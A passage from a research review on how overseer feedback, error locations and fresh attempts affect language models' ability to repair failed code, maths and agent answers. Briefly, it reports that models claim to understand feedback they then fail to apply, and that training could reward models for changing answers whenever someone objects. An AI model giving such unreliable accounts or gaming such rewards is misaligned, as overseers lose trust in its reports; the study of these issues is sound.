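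Al Awad and Ivanov (2026), in *Loc2Repair*, tested three open models that could search each project freely. Without hints, the models solved 44.7% of problems. Naming the files that needed changing raised this to 52.4%, and individual models gained 6.6 to 9.2 points. File names predicted by two small models raised it to 48.9% and 49.1%, over half of the gain from naming the correct files, although the small models' first choice of file was right less than two thirds of the time.

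Over 1,500 attempts, providing the true file names turned 230 failures into successes and 114 successes into failures, a net gain of 7.7 points. Each model tried each problem only once per condition, so many of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs. Nearly half of the problems remained unsolved even with the right files named.

A file can be thousands of lines long, so perhaps the models needed a more exact location. *RGFL* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2026) examined this with a system that picks files, then program elements (functions, classes and global variables), then lines, and then writes a fix. The researchers improved the first two stages by having Gemini 2.5 Pro explain what each candidate file or element does before ranking it. This raised the share of problems for which the system picked exactly the right elements from 36% to 69%, but raised the share it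 solved only from 51.6% to 58.2%.

Sepidband and colleagues then took the 209 problems that the system had failed to solve and replaced its wrong locations with the true ones, level by level. Given the true files, the system solved 14 of the 28 problems where it had chosen the wrong file. It solved 29 of 111 when given the true elements and 33 of 175 when given the true lines. In another 21 problems, it had found every location correctly and still written a bad fix. These results may overstate the benefit of correct locations, because the researchers did not report how many of the failed problems a rerun with the old locations would have solved. Jha addressed this kind of doubt by pointing a model to unrelated lines as a control.

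An exact location can also hinder a repair. In 70 of the failed problems, the system had the right file but the wrong element, and supplying the true element did not help. When Sepidband and colleagues gave the model only the file, it solved nine of the 70. One fix required a new method that accepted an argument called "alias", following a pattern elsewhere in the file. The model copied the pattern when it had the whole file, but left the argument out when the experimenters directed it to particular elements.

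### How much surrounding code helps

In *On the Role of Fault Localization Context for LLM-Based Program Repair*, three of the same researchers, Sepidband, Pham and Hemmati (2026), varied what GPT-5-mini could see across 61 set-ups. The model had one attempt at each problem and could not search the project. It solved 3.6% of problems when shown no code and 56.2% when shown the faulty files. This jump is little evidence about the value of showing the location, since without the files the model had no code to repair.

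When GPT-5-mini was told which files were faulty, also naming the faulty elements within them raised the share of problems it solved to 59.0%, and adding the exact lines raised it to 59.8%. Naming the lines without the elements gave 56.4%, almost the same as naming the files alone. Across twelve pairs of set-ups that differed only in whether the model knew the exact lines, the effect ranged from 12 fewer problems solved to 9 more, out of 500, and averaged zero. The faulty files ran to about 12,000 tokens on average and the faulty passages to about 14 lines, so if finding those lines had been the hard part, naming them should have helped a lot. Once it had the right file, GPT-5-mini seems either to have found the lines from the problem description or to have failed for some other reason.

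The best result, 63.4%, came from combining exact lines with related files and elements that another model had selected. Wider context helped when the fix depended on code elsewhere. In one problem, the Django web framework wrongly rejected certain database fields as not unique. GPT-5-mini invented its own rough test for uniqueness when it was given only the faulty file, but found and used the framework's existing list of unique fields when it was also given related files.

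In other cases, the extra code was a distraction. A geometry function gave the distance between the points (2, 0) and (1, 0, 2) as 1 instead of √5 because it ignored the third coordinate. Given only the faulty element, GPT-5-mini correctly filled in the missing coordinate with a zero. When also given related code for two- and three-dimensional points, it treated such comparisons as invalid and made the function report an error.

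### Slips and misunderstandings

Location is most likely to be enough when the error is a slip, meaning the model can do the step but did it badly. If it worked out that the car took 3 hours to cover 120 km and then wrote 120 / 3 = 45, "Check your last line" would probably be enough feedback. The same is true of a bug with a small, self-contained fix. In another Django problem, GPT-5-mini made the right small change when given only the faulty file, but when given more files it rewrote a larger block and broke the indentation.

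The model's error in the car problem was a misunderstanding. Its second line, (30 + 60) / 2 = 45, is correct arithmetic, so a model that rechecks that line may find nothing wrong with it. The feedback needs to explain what the model misunderstood.

Misunderstandings are also harder to locate. Srivatsa and colleagues found that models tended to place misunderstandings well after the step where they occurred, but showed no such tendency with calculation mistakes. Li proposes a similar division between shallow calculation errors, which a second look can catch, and deeper errors in setting up the problem, which require rethinking the approach. The support for Li's division is thin because the models classified their own errors. None of these studies gave models the true locations of both kinds of error and compared the repair rates, so the division remains an inference from individual cases and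 from how models misplace errors.

The clearest case where showing the error's location isn't enough is when the model lacks the knowledge to fix it. In the example of the unpublished learning rate, a model that knows which line to change still has to guess the new value.

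## The case that a fresh attempt does as well as feedback

The more often a model tries again, the more errors it will repair by chance. If it solves a certain kind of problem 30% of the time, one fresh attempt will repair 30% of its failures, and four attempts will repair 76% (1 − 0.7^4). Sceptics argue that feedback often gets the credit for such repairs.

Sceptics add that feedback can do harm, because the model's context usually still includes the failed answer along with the feedback. The model may then patch that answer when starting again would have worked better.

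A fresh attempt still needs an overseer to notice that the first answer is wrong. Sceptics accept that this judgement is useful, but doubt that anything the overseer adds to it helps.

### Located edits against fresh attempts

Jha compared fresh attempts directly with feedback, using 488 failed programs that three models with 26 to 32 billion parameters (Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, Qwen3.6-27B and Gemma 4 26B) had written for three benchmarks. For each failed program, the model made 16 fresh attempts, 16 located edits and 16 random edits. For a located edit, Jha removed the most suspicious lines, and the model filled the gap while seeing the code before and after it. For a random edit, the model filled an equally long gap at an unrelated place. The random edits test whether located edits work because they are in the right place or just because they are small. In both kinds of edit, the model learned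 nothing about the error except where the gap was.

Jha found the suspicious lines with a standard formula from software testing. A line is suspicious if failing tests run it and passing tests don't. Its score is the number of failing tests that run it, divided by √(F × R), where F is the total number of failing tests and R is the number of tests, passing or failing, that run the line. If a program fails four tests, a line run by only those four scores 4 / √(4 × 4) = 1. If twelve passing tests also run the line, it scores 4 / √(4 × 16) = 0.5.

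With the tests a user would see, the formula located a suspect passage in only 44 of the 488 programs (9.0%). Another 212 programs passed all of those tests and failed only hidden ones, so a user would have seen no sign of an error. To get a larger sample, Jha also used the hidden tests, which raised the 44 to 177. In most of the remaining programs, the same tests ran nearly every line, so the suspect passage covered more than 60% of the program.

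The table gives the results for those 177 programs (176 for the fresh attempts).

| Type of retry | Tries that succeeded | Programs repaired within 16 tries | Tries that reproduced the failed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh attempt | 10.1% | 49 | 10.2% |
| Located edit | 4.4% | 12 | 48.9% |
| Random edit | 1.1% | 2 | 41.4% |

In about half of the located edits, the model put back exactly the code that Jha had removed. The model had written the surrounding code, which still implied the same missing lines. This repetition doesn't fully explain why fresh attempts did better, because they also did better among the tries that changed something (11.3% against 8.5%). Removing about five lines instead of one didn't help much. The model then rarely put back the same code, but it still repaired fewer programs than with fresh attempts.

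A located edit takes about 22 tokens, compared with 371 for a new program. But 16 located edits repaired only 6.8% of the programs, fewer than the first fresh attempt alone.

The location probably mattered somewhat. Located edits repaired 11 programs that random edits didn't, and random edits repaired one that located edits didn't. But the difference was not clear in any single model, and Jha calls it suggestive. Tyen and colleagues also found that restarting from the true error worked better than restarting from a random place, but they didn't compare either with starting over.

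The fresh attempts' advantage is less certain in practice than the table suggests, because it depends on hidden tests that no user has. On the 44 programs whose errors Jha could locate with visible tests, 12.4% of fresh attempts and 10.7% of located edits succeeded, a difference too small to show which is better. Results also varied by model. Fresh attempts did clearly better for both Qwen models and for Mistral Small 24B, which Jha added later (11.9% against 0.6%). Located edits did slightly better for Gemma, but the difference could be due to chance.

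### The pull of the failed answer

Two other studies from 2026 let small models rewrite the whole program, so a narrow gap can't explain their results. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back*, Verma (2026) gave Qwen2.5-Coder models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters up to eight retries on each short Python task they had failed. The model either started afresh or received its failed program with one of three messages: a statement that the program was wrong, the test output (the failing input, the expected result and the actual result), or the test output with an instruction to diagnose the error before rewriting.

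The 1.5B model solved 56.6% of tasks at first, 68.8% after either test output or a bare complaint, and 74.9% with fresh attempts. It fixed 28% of its failures with test output and 42% by starting over. In a study with no other comparison, the 12.2-point gain from test output would look like good evidence for feedback. The 3B model also did best with fresh attempts. For the 7B model, all four conditions ended between 80.2% and 82.8%, with no reliable difference between fresh attempts and the rest.

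Verma's explanation is that models anchor on the failed program. When they could see it, 33% to 68% of their retries were nearly identical to the previous try, compared with 2% to 14% of fresh attempts. Longer prompts don't seem to be the cause, since adding two solved examples from other tasks made no measurable difference. Asking the model to diagnose its error reduced the repetition, but never clearly beat a fresh attempt and used 2.5 to 5.5 times as many tokens.

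Verma also found that seeing the failed program lowered a model's score less when its first attempts were better. This is partly because a stronger model has fewer failures left to repair. As a share of those failures, the loss from adding the failed program and a bare complaint was 14% to 18% in the four weakest of six set-ups, and 11% and 7% in the two strongest. The loss still seems to shrink with ability, but less steeply than it does in the raw scores.

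*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) separated the parts of the feedback. The study used three models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters and 290 cases in which none of a model's eight earlier programs had passed the visible tests. This selection should put fresh attempts at a disadvantage, since eight had already failed. The model had four more tries in each condition.

| What the model saw besides the task | Cases repaired out of 290 |
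|---|---|
| Nothing (fresh attempt) | 26 |
| A sentence saying that its solution had failed | 23 |
| Up to six failed tests | 15 |
| Its failed program and the sentence | 8 |
| Its failed program, the sentence and generic reminders | 11 |
| Its failed program, the sentence and up to six failed tests | 26 |

The sentence was "Your solution failed the tests. Write a corrected, different solution." It did little harm by itself, so most of the drop from 26 to 8 came from adding the failed program or from the resulting longer prompt. Adding the failed tests reversed the drop. Generic reminders in the same format did not, which suggests that the models used the content of the tests. But even with the full feedback, the models did only as well as they would have with a fresh attempt.

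Fresh attempts and full feedback each repaired 20 cases that the other didn't. Some of that is luck, since a second set of fresh attempts would also have repaired different cases. İşcan noticed afterwards that full feedback did better than fresh attempts when the earlier program had passed at least a third of the visible tests, and worse when it had passed none. That would make sense if only nearly correct programs are worth patching, but in İşcan's follow-up, showing models their near misses worked no better than a placebo with the useful content removed.

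İşcan and Verma disagree about whether test results help a model that can see its failed program. The evidence that test results help is fragile, because in a second sample of 60 cases the failed tests did slightly worse than generic reminders, although only four cases separated the two. Feedback did not reliably beat a fresh attempt in either study.

Reading a failed answer can also hurt larger models, and on tasks other than code. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. It compared clean starts with attempts made after reading a wrong solution, often one written by another model. One task was to combine four numbers to make 24. On the harder of these puzzles, GPT-OSS-120B solved 77.3% from a clean start but 62.6% after reading a wrong solution that the prompt repeatedly labelled incorrect.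 Qwen3-32B fell from 78.5% to 60.5%. Answers written after reading a wrong solution were also more similar to it in structure than answers from a clean start were.

The one exception was a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, where five of the six models shown wrong solutions labelled as wrong scored 4 to 13 points higher than they did from a clean start. Ruling out one option may have helped, but that can't be the whole explanation, because all six did worse on a science test that is also multiple choice.

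### Replies from larger models

The harm is much smaller in the strongest models that Cheng and colleagues tested. On competition mathematics, one wrong solution without a label lowered GPT-5's score by at most about six points and Gemini 3 Pro's by at most four, and on some problem sets it did not lower their scores at all.

Larger models can also gain from seeing what went wrong. In *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (Arimbur, 2026), models either made five fresh attempts at each of 164 programming problems or made one attempt and up to four repairs after seeing the error message. Llama 3.1 8B solved 79.9% with fresh attempts and 76.8% with repair. Repair did better than fresh attempts for Llama 3.3 70B (93.3% against 90.9%) and Llama 4 Scout (89.6% against 86.0%), while Qwen3 32B solved 92.7% either way.

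These margins amount to a few problems each, and Arimbur added randomness to the fresh attempts but not to the repairs, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of repair. Repair also used fewer tokens than fresh attempts, whereas Verma found the opposite. One likely reason is that Verma's models stopped at their first success in every condition, while Arimbur drew all five fresh attempts for every problem.

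*More Bang for the Buck* (2026) reports a similar split on school mathematics. An 8B model did slightly worse when shown its last answer and told that it was wrong than with plain repetition. With a budget averaging two tries per problem, a 70B model solved 78.9% of problems with this feedback and 49.6% with plain repetition. Some of that gain may have come from a limit of five tries on any one problem, which stopped the model from using up its budget on the hardest ones.

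### When a targeted intervention beat rerunning

Jha's located edits are also a poor stand-in for what an overseer does. The locations came from tests rather than from a person who had read the program, and the model got no explanation and could change only the code inside the gap. If the fix also required a change further down, the program would still have been broken after the model filled the gap correctly.

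Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Repair or Resample?*, tested a less restrictive kind of targeting. They collected 536 failed runs by teams of AI agents on web tasks, such as finding a fact or changing a setting on a site. A detector made of fixed rules and a judging model flagged steps where the agents appeared to break a constraint, repeat actions without progress, ignore an error, or act against the plan. The experimenters then restored the run up to the flagged step, added an instruction suited to the problem, and let the agents continue from there, so everything after that step could change.

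One such intervention repaired 20.15% of the failures, while rerunning the whole task repaired 6.90%, even with up to three tries. The intervention did best in all three agent systems tested.

Other results in the same study support the sceptics. Asking the agents to reflect on their failed answer before each of three retries repaired 4.29%, and advice from a separate critic repaired 3.73%, so both did worse than rerunning. Intervening at a random step also repaired 3.73%. Feedback therefore beat a fresh start only when it was tied to a specific step and symptom. Luan and colleagues didn't test the choice of step and the instruction separately, so either could account for most of the gain.

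The fresh attempts in this study might also have repaired more errors if they had been more varied. All the runs used one model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with randomness turned off, and about two thirds of the reruns failed in the same way as the original. However, at least one of the successful reruns was a lucky guess. The agents had to find how often it had snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve over ten years. They never found the weather records, but in one rerun they gave the accepted answer of 30% based on general historical patterns.

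### What a fresh attempt cannot supply

Trying again only helps if the model can sometimes get the answer right unaided. It won't reliably supply a missing fact, such as an unpublished learning rate. This is the main limit on the view that a fresh attempt does as well as feedback. The benchmarks used to support that view mostly don't test for it, because they consist of short, self-contained programming tasks whose descriptions are meant to contain everything a model needs.

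Someone also has to pick out the successful attempt. Jha counted a program as repaired if any of 16 tries passed the tests, which a computer can check in seconds. A person reviewing 16 drafts of a contract would have to read them all. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tested a weak check on database queries written by GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini. The system accepted the first of three attempts that returned any result, and the answers scored about 11% worse than those from a single attempt. Correcting one query step by step with information from the database improved the answers.

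### The control that a claim about feedback needs

A study that credits feedback with repairing errors should compare attempts made after feedback with fresh attempts by the same model on the same failures, using the same number of tries, randomness and stopping rule for both. Olausson and colleagues found in 2024 that repair was often no better than drawing more independent samples.

Comparing feedback with fresh attempts can't show which part of the feedback worked. To separate the effect of the overseer's explanation from the effect of seeing the old answer, some runs should show the model its failed answer and say only that it is wrong. Tests of whether an error's location helps should include runs that give a random location, and tests of whether the feedback's content helps should include runs with filler of similar length. Studies that use graded hints, such as the six depths in *Benchmarking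 Code Improvement with Progressive, Adaptive, and Interactive Feedback* (Le, Yadavally and colleagues, 2026), need a run with no hint for the same reason.

By this standard, the evidence from research code for more detailed feedback is incomplete. Miao and colleagues gave models ten rounds at every level of detail, so extra tries can't explain why more detail helped. But they didn't run ten fresh attempts for comparison. Some of the improvement may only have offset the harm of working from a failed program, as feedback about failed tests did in İşcan's experiment.

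The comparison should also include answers that were right the first time, because a fresh attempt can get them wrong. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times, and 85 of the 162 repeats failed. An overseer who wrongly rejects a right answer and asks for a fresh attempt may get a wrong one.

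## The case that models fail to use good feedback

Feedback can repair an error only if the model uses it. A model may overlook the feedback, misread it, or accept it and then repeat the mistake. On this view, a better-informed overseer helps little beyond a certain point, because repair is then limited by what the model does with the feedback.

Suppose an overseer's messages contain what the model needs 90% of the time, and the model uses such messages properly 60% of the time. The repair rate is then 54% (0.9 × 0.6). Perfecting the messages alone would raise it only to 60%, while getting the model to use good messages 90% of the time would raise it to 81%. This assumes that the two factors are independent, which they may not be, since a clearer message is probably also easier to use.

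Some failures do seem to lie with the model, such as the research-code tasks that GPT-5 left unsolved even when the overseer supplied the correct code. Jiang and colleagues give an example from mathematics. The task is to find the chance that a point chosen at random inside a rectangle is closer to the centre than to any corner. The answer is 1/2, because each of the rectangle's four equal quarters has the centre and one of the rectangle's corners at opposite ends, and half of the quarter's area is closer to each. Llama 4 Scout, an open model from Meta, answered 1/4 because it treated the region as a smaller rectangle with sides half as long. The simulated overseer explained that the region's boundary generally runs along slanting lines, halfway between the centre and each corner. When the experimenters asked whether it had updated its understanding, the model answered yes and restated the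 point correctly, but it then described the region as a square and answered 1/4 again.

### Ten rounds with the answer key

This example comes from *Feedback Friction*, the study that provides the main evidence for feedback resistance. Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 4 Scout, Llama 4 Maverick, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking. The nine tasks were mathematics problems (AIME 2024 and MATH-500), trivia questions (TriviaQA and PopQA), exams covering many subjects (MMLU and MMLU Pro), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), and two sets of five-digit multiplications, one of which used the rules of base 16.

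The models had up to ten rounds of feedback, with all their earlier attempts and the replies to them in view. The feedback was of three kinds:

- a bare complaint
- an explanation that the model itself wrote after seeing the right answer
- an explanation that GPT-4.1 mini wrote after seeing the right answer

Whoever wrote an explanation also had a worked solution for the mathematics, science and multiplication tasks, but only the final answer for the other tasks. A filter masked the final answer in every message.

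The models solved more problems when the feedback was more detailed. On AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems, Maverick solved 22 (73.3%) with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations and 14 (46.7%) with bare complaints. With the explanations, Scout solved ten more problems and Llama 3.3 solved eight more. On GPQA, the three models gained between 6.6 and 13.1 percentage points, and Maverick reached 96.5%. Jiang and colleagues left the Claude models out of this comparison because of the cost.

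By themselves, these gains support the view that more detailed feedback repairs more errors. The argument that models resist feedback is based on the errors that remained. Accuracy usually rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly. This slowdown is weak evidence of resistance, because each round removes the problems that are easiest for the model to fix and leaves the harder ones.

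### Target accuracy and the remaining failures

Jiang and colleagues therefore compare each model's final score with a target accuracy, the score it would reach if it made full use of all the feedback. They give no formula, but they say that poor feedback lowers the target, so the target is probably the final score plus the failures they attribute to resistance. If a model ends at 80%, and 70% of its remaining failures are due to resistance, its target would be 80 + 0.7 × 20 = 94%. Every model ended below its target on every task. On AIME, the best models fell 15% to 25% short, or roughly five to seven problems.

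On this reading, what needs fixing depends on how the remaining failures are classified. OpenAI's o4-mini sorted the two Claude models' failures on four tasks into resistance to feedback, poor feedback and other causes. It attributed 62.8% to 100% of the failures to resistance, depending on the model and task. The shares were lowest on MMLU Pro (64.6% without extended thinking and 62.8% with it) and TriviaQA (72.4% and 71.7%). They were 100% for both models on AIME, but only a handful of problems were involved. The 85.7% share for Claude with extended thinking on GPQA would fit six failures out of seven.

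Two people labelled a sample of the failures by hand, and o4-mini's labels agreed with theirs 96% of the time. However, o4-mini's instructions defined resistance as a failure to "incorporate feedback properly", which also covers a model that tries to follow the feedback but makes a mistake. A model that ignores feedback needs a different remedy from one that lacks the skill to apply it.

Masking makes the label even harder to apply. In one example of resistance, Scout had answered that wheat began the Third Agricultural Revolution, which was wrong according to the answer key. GPT-4.1 mini told it to look for the cereal that researchers first targeted for higher yields. Wheat fits that description rather well, and the message contained no evidence against it. Scout answered wheat again. It is hard to see how making full use of the message would have changed its answer.

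The same problem affects trivia in general. If a model doesn't know a name and the overseer isn't allowed to give it, the model can't work it out by reading the feedback carefully. o4-mini could class a question as beyond the model's knowledge, but it put at most 2.6% of the TriviaQA failures outside the resistance and poor-feedback categories. In the multiplication tasks, the filter also masked the intermediate products, so the models had to do nearly all of the arithmetic themselves. No model got more than 20% of the base-16 problems right after ten rounds, and many of those failures may have happened because the models couldn't do the arithmetic. But on ordinary multiplication, both Claude models ended with nearly perfect scores under the same masking.

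Some of the resistance is surely real, as the rectangle example shows, but 63% to 100% is best read as an upper estimate. A run without masking would show how much resistance remains when the message contains everything the model needs.

### The search for a cause

Jiang and colleagues tested several explanations for this resistance to feedback and ruled most of them out. Harder reasoning did not make models more resistant, since Scout improved more on six-digit multiplications than on five-digit ones. Familiarity with the subject did not predict resistance either. On PopQA, accuracy before or after feedback had no consistent relation to how often people looked up the subject or the answer on Wikipedia. Formatting the prompt as a conversation instead of a single text made little difference.

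The three Llama models did not all get stuck on the same questions either. Of the GPQA questions that at least one of them failed, all three failed only 6.9%. The share was 0.7% for five-digit multiplication and 35.7% for AIME (5 of 14). This suggests that most of the questions were fair and the messages usable, because another model answered those questions correctly under the same procedure.

Jiang and colleagues support only one explanation, which is that models are less likely to correct an answer when they are more confident in it. To measure confidence, they had the model answer the same question 50 times with some randomness, grouped the replies by final answer, and calculated the entropy −Σ p log p, where p is each answer's share of the replies. The entropy is 0 if all 50 replies agree and 0.69 if they split evenly between two answers. Feedback repaired almost none of the errors when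 entropy was near zero, and 40% to 80% of them when it was high.

This result is partly circular because, according to the paper's description of the method, the model's input included the feedback when it gave the 50 replies. If a model gave the same wrong answer all 50 times, the correction had already failed to change its answer. An appendix reports a different measure, the average probability that the model gave to each word fragment of its first answer. This predicted whether that answer was right but did not reliably predict how much feedback would help.

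An overseer learns almost nothing from a model's statement that it understands the feedback. The models reported that they understood it more than 95% of the time and that they would update their view more than 96% of the time, including on questions they then got wrong again.

Jiang and colleagues also tried two remedies on the Llama 4 models. Adding more randomness in each round produced more varied answers but hardly any more correct ones. The second remedy kept the added randomness and had the model generate 25 answers per round. The experimenters discarded any that had already failed and picked one of the rest at random. This worked better, though scores stayed below their targets. Ruling out failed answers would by itself produce some of the gain, especially on multiple-choice questions, so the gain doesn't show that the models made better use of the explanations.

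### Telling the model and editing its answer

Models might use corrections better if they didn't have to interpret them. Choi and colleagues describe three ways a model can fail after a message: it breaks something that was right, repeats its mistake, or makes the requested change and then makes an error further on. They suspect that the conversational format is part of the cause, because the wrong answer stays in the conversation and the model has to match a separate instruction to the right passage.

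Choi and colleagues used logic puzzles to measure each failure. A solver program found the wrong cells in the model's grid and gave the model the right value for up to four of them, such as "the name of House 1 is Eric, not Alice". The researchers measured the share of flagged cells that the model corrected and the share of right cells that it kept. To see how far a correction spread, they also measured the share of wrong cells that it corrected although the feedback had not mentioned them. For example, if a clue puts the milk drinker next door to Eric, moving Eric to House 1 should also lead the model to put the milk in House 2.

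Three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters kept more than 90% of their correct cells throughout the conversation. But they accepted fewer of the flagged corrections as it went on, and eventually corrected less than 10% of the unmentioned errors. The message gave the correct value, so neither masking nor vague feedback can explain why the models did not always adopt it.

Later rounds contain the puzzles that the models found harder, which could account for some of the decline. Choi and colleagues therefore had the models redo each revision with only the puzzle, the latest answer and the latest feedback. Seeing the full history helped the models keep correct cells, but it made two of the three worse at working out further corrections. Its effect on flagged cells varied by model, so a long conversation isn't always the reason a model misses an explicit correction.

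In their alternative, in-place feedback, the overseer rewrites the wrong passage and deletes whatever depended on it, and the model continues writing from there. GPT-5-mini wrote the feedback with access to the right answer, and a second GPT-5-mini agent turned it into an edit. To separate the effect of the edit from the effect of continuing from it, Choi and colleagues also sent the edited answer to the model as an ordinary message, along with the full conversation. The table gives accuracy in percent after nine rounds of feedback.

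| Task and model | Before feedback | Feedback as a message | Edited answer as a message | In-place edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 10.3 | 46.0 | 61.1 | 69.1 |
| GPQA, Gemma 3 4B | 5.6 | 27.0 | 51.6 | 53.2 |
| MATH-hard, Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 86.2 | 85.8 | 92.8 |
| MATH-hard, Gemma 3 4B | 49.2 | 82.8 | 84.6 | 87.6 |

On a 126-question version of GPQA without answer options, Qwen2.5-7B got 58 questions right when told about its errors and 87 right when the agent edited them. Sending the model the edited answer as a message produced about two thirds of that gain. On the mathematics problems, such a message made little difference, and most of the gain came from having the model continue directly from the edit.

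This is strong evidence that small models fail to use much of the feedback they get. But the full 23 points can't be attributed to unused feedback, because the editing agent, GPT-5-mini, did part of the repair. Turning "you used the wrong formula here" into a correct line takes understanding, and GPT-5-mini is a far stronger model than Qwen2.5-7B. A check of its edits on MATH-hard found that 40.6% were appropriate and only 1.6% rewrote sound material beyond what the feedback covered. Most of the others applied the feedback only in part or deleted too much, so a careful human editor might do better.

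Choi and colleagues repeated the test with incomplete feedback, which located the error in the answer but didn't say how to fix it. In-place edits still did better than messages. On GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B reached 23.0% with edits and 15.9% with messages, and Gemma 3 4B reached 15.1% and 11.1%. Deleting the wrong passage seems to help even when the overseer has no correction to replace it.

But in the same results, what the overseer knew mattered more than how well the model used the feedback, at least for Qwen2.5-7B on these questions. When the overseer stopped suggesting fixes, the model's score fell by 30 points if feedback came as messages and by 46 if it came as edits. Changing how the feedback was delivered moved the score by at most 23 points.

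The advantage of editing was also smaller in larger models. After four rounds on GPQA, it was 11.1 points for Qwen2.5-7B and 23.8 for Gemma 3 4B, but 7.1 for Gemma 3 27B and 2.4 for Llama 3.1 70B. Choi and colleagues suggest that the larger models had less room to improve and had more training in following instructions. The first explanation doesn't fit the GPQA results, because both larger models still got nearly half of the questions wrong with messages.

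People noticed the same failures in the user study, where 15 researchers corrected summaries that Gemma 3 27B had written of papers they knew well. They used messages, direct edits, or whichever they preferred for each correction, and rated the results from 1 to 10. Direct editing was less tiring than sending messages and scored higher for satisfaction and for how well the model accepted corrections, left good text alone and improved related passages. Participants complained that after a message the model repeated mistakes they had corrected and undid edits they had already accepted.

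Free choice between messages and direct editing scored highest on every measure. Several people used messages to restructure a summary and then fixed the details by hand. Direct editing was less useful to people who could see that a passage was wrong but didn't know how to fix it. The ratings are people's own opinions of the summaries, which nobody scored independently.

### Copying the failed attempt

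A model may copy a failed answer that stays in its context, even after feedback that the answer failed. *Feedback That Backfires* (Gumaan, 2026) measured this in six small models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters. The main task was calling software tools, for example to look up a contact or write a file. The feedback was the error message that the software returned when a call failed.

Gumaan compared the probability that the model would write a particular faulty call before and after the conversation recorded that call and its error message:

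gain = log P(faulty call before) − log P(faulty call after)

A positive gain means the record made the model less likely to repeat the faulty call. The gain was negative for all six models. On average, each token of the faulty call became about 2.8 times as probable. When the choice was limited to four calls, one of them correct, the average probability of the faulty one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. With randomness turned off, the models would have reproduced the faulty call exactly in 19% of cases, compared with none before the failure.

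That 19% combines very different rates across models. The three SmolLM2 models would have repeated the faulty call in 43%, 41% and 27% of cases, while the other three would have done so in 3% or fewer. Gumaan also created the faulty calls by altering correct ones, so the models were unlikely to produce them from the start.

To find the cause, Gumaan replaced the error message with a neutral note that the system had recorded the call. The faulty call followed by this note still produced 83% of the increase. The likely mechanism is a kind of copying that earlier research found inside language models. When a model begins to repeat text from its context, such as a faulty call, some of its components find the earlier passage and raise the probability of whatever came next there. The correct call also became more likely, since it shared most of its text with the faulty one, but the faulty call's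 probability rose more.

The error message had only a small effect. In tool calls, it made repetition slightly more likely, perhaps because it repeated the names of the tool and the argument. In a second test, where three of the models repaired short programs, error messages made repetition slightly less likely on average, but copying increased it by much more. Models may read a correction and still repeat the error, which would help explain Verma's finding that retries made with the failed program in view were often nearly identical to it.

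If copying is the cause, clearer wording shouldn't help much. Neither longer error messages with a hint nor an instruction not to repeat failed calls measurably changed the probability of repeating the call. Replacing the failed call with a short description of the failure removed about three quarters of the repetition effect. Replacing it with only a note that the first attempt had failed worked at least as well, so the benefit came from taking the faulty text away.

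Gumaan then let one model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, work through 24 tasks by itself with randomness turned off.

| What happened after a failed call | Tasks solved | Failed calls that repeated an earlier one |
|---|---|---|
| Call and error message stayed in view | 42% | 31% |
| The same, plus an instruction not to repeat | 58% | 24% |
| A description replaced the call | 33% | 16% |
| The system deleted the failed step | 33% | 80% |
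| The system blocked the exact text of failed calls | 42% | 8% |

Deleting the failed step gave the model the same input as before, so it usually made the same call. A fresh attempt therefore needs some randomness or a change to the model's input.

Blocking repeats did not change the number of solved tasks. In one run, the blocked model kept the same faulty call and added pieces of the error message to it. The instruction not to repeat helped the model solve four more tasks, although its effect on repetition was too small to distinguish from chance. Copying is one obstacle to repair, but it may not be the largest for a model this small. About 18% of the model's actions were ordinary sentences where the task needed a tool call.

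### Newer models

All three studies used models that were small or are now old. The strongest, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, dates from early 2025. Gumaan found that larger models within a family copied less, but the largest model tested had 1.7 billion parameters, and the fitted trend can't be used to reliably estimate the size at which the effect would disappear.

Results from 2026 suggest that stronger models use most of the feedback they get. Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked a larger and a smaller model to improve 2,000 answers with planted errors, with and without feedback that described the problem. With feedback, the larger model fixed 95.6% of the errors, up from 86.3% without it, and the smaller model fixed 77.9%, up from 42.7%. On a more natural set of 1,000 cases, feedback raised the share resolved from 70% to 89% for the larger model and from 26% to 53% for the smaller one.

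In both tests, the overseer's description of the problem cut the larger model's unresolved cases by about two thirds, which is hard to reconcile with a general inability to use feedback. But about a third remained unresolved. Planted errors may also be easier to fix than a model's own, because the model has no tendency to produce them.

How well a model uses feedback seems to depend as much on the task as on the model's age. Claude Opus 4.1 eventually passed nearly every problem in RefineBench when given the checklist items it had failed, while the newer Claude Opus 4.6 corrected only about two thirds of its tool-use errors in CCTU after detailed error messages. Checklist items often specify what the answer should contain, whereas an error message may leave the model to work out a new plan.

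### Training models to use feedback

If the limit lies in the model, training should be able to raise it. Jiang and colleagues name fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (which rewards a model for good results) as the most promising next steps, but lacked the resources to try them on models as large as theirs. Choi and colleagues cite instruction training as a reason their larger models kept accepting corrections in later rounds. This is a guess, because those models also differed from the small ones in size and many other ways.

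Choi and colleagues cite 2025 work by Wu and colleagues, who used reinforcement learning to make models better at interacting with users. Gumaan suggests adapting unlikelihood training, which lowers the probability of text that a model should avoid, to discourage models from copying failed attempts. Neither method has yet had the most relevant test, a comparison of how often trained and untrained models repair the same errors when given the same feedback.

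If every complaint in the data for such training is true, a model can earn its reward by changing its answer whenever someone objects, without weighing the objection. Its repair rate and breakage rate would both rise. To prevent this, the training data would need to include false complaints about right answers, with a reward for keeping the answer.

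## Whether stronger models need less detailed feedback

A stronger model can work out more on its own, so an overseer's explanation should add less. But a stronger model also gets the easy problems right, and the errors it still makes may be ones it can't detect or explain without help. In that case, detailed feedback would matter more per error for a stronger model than for a weaker one.

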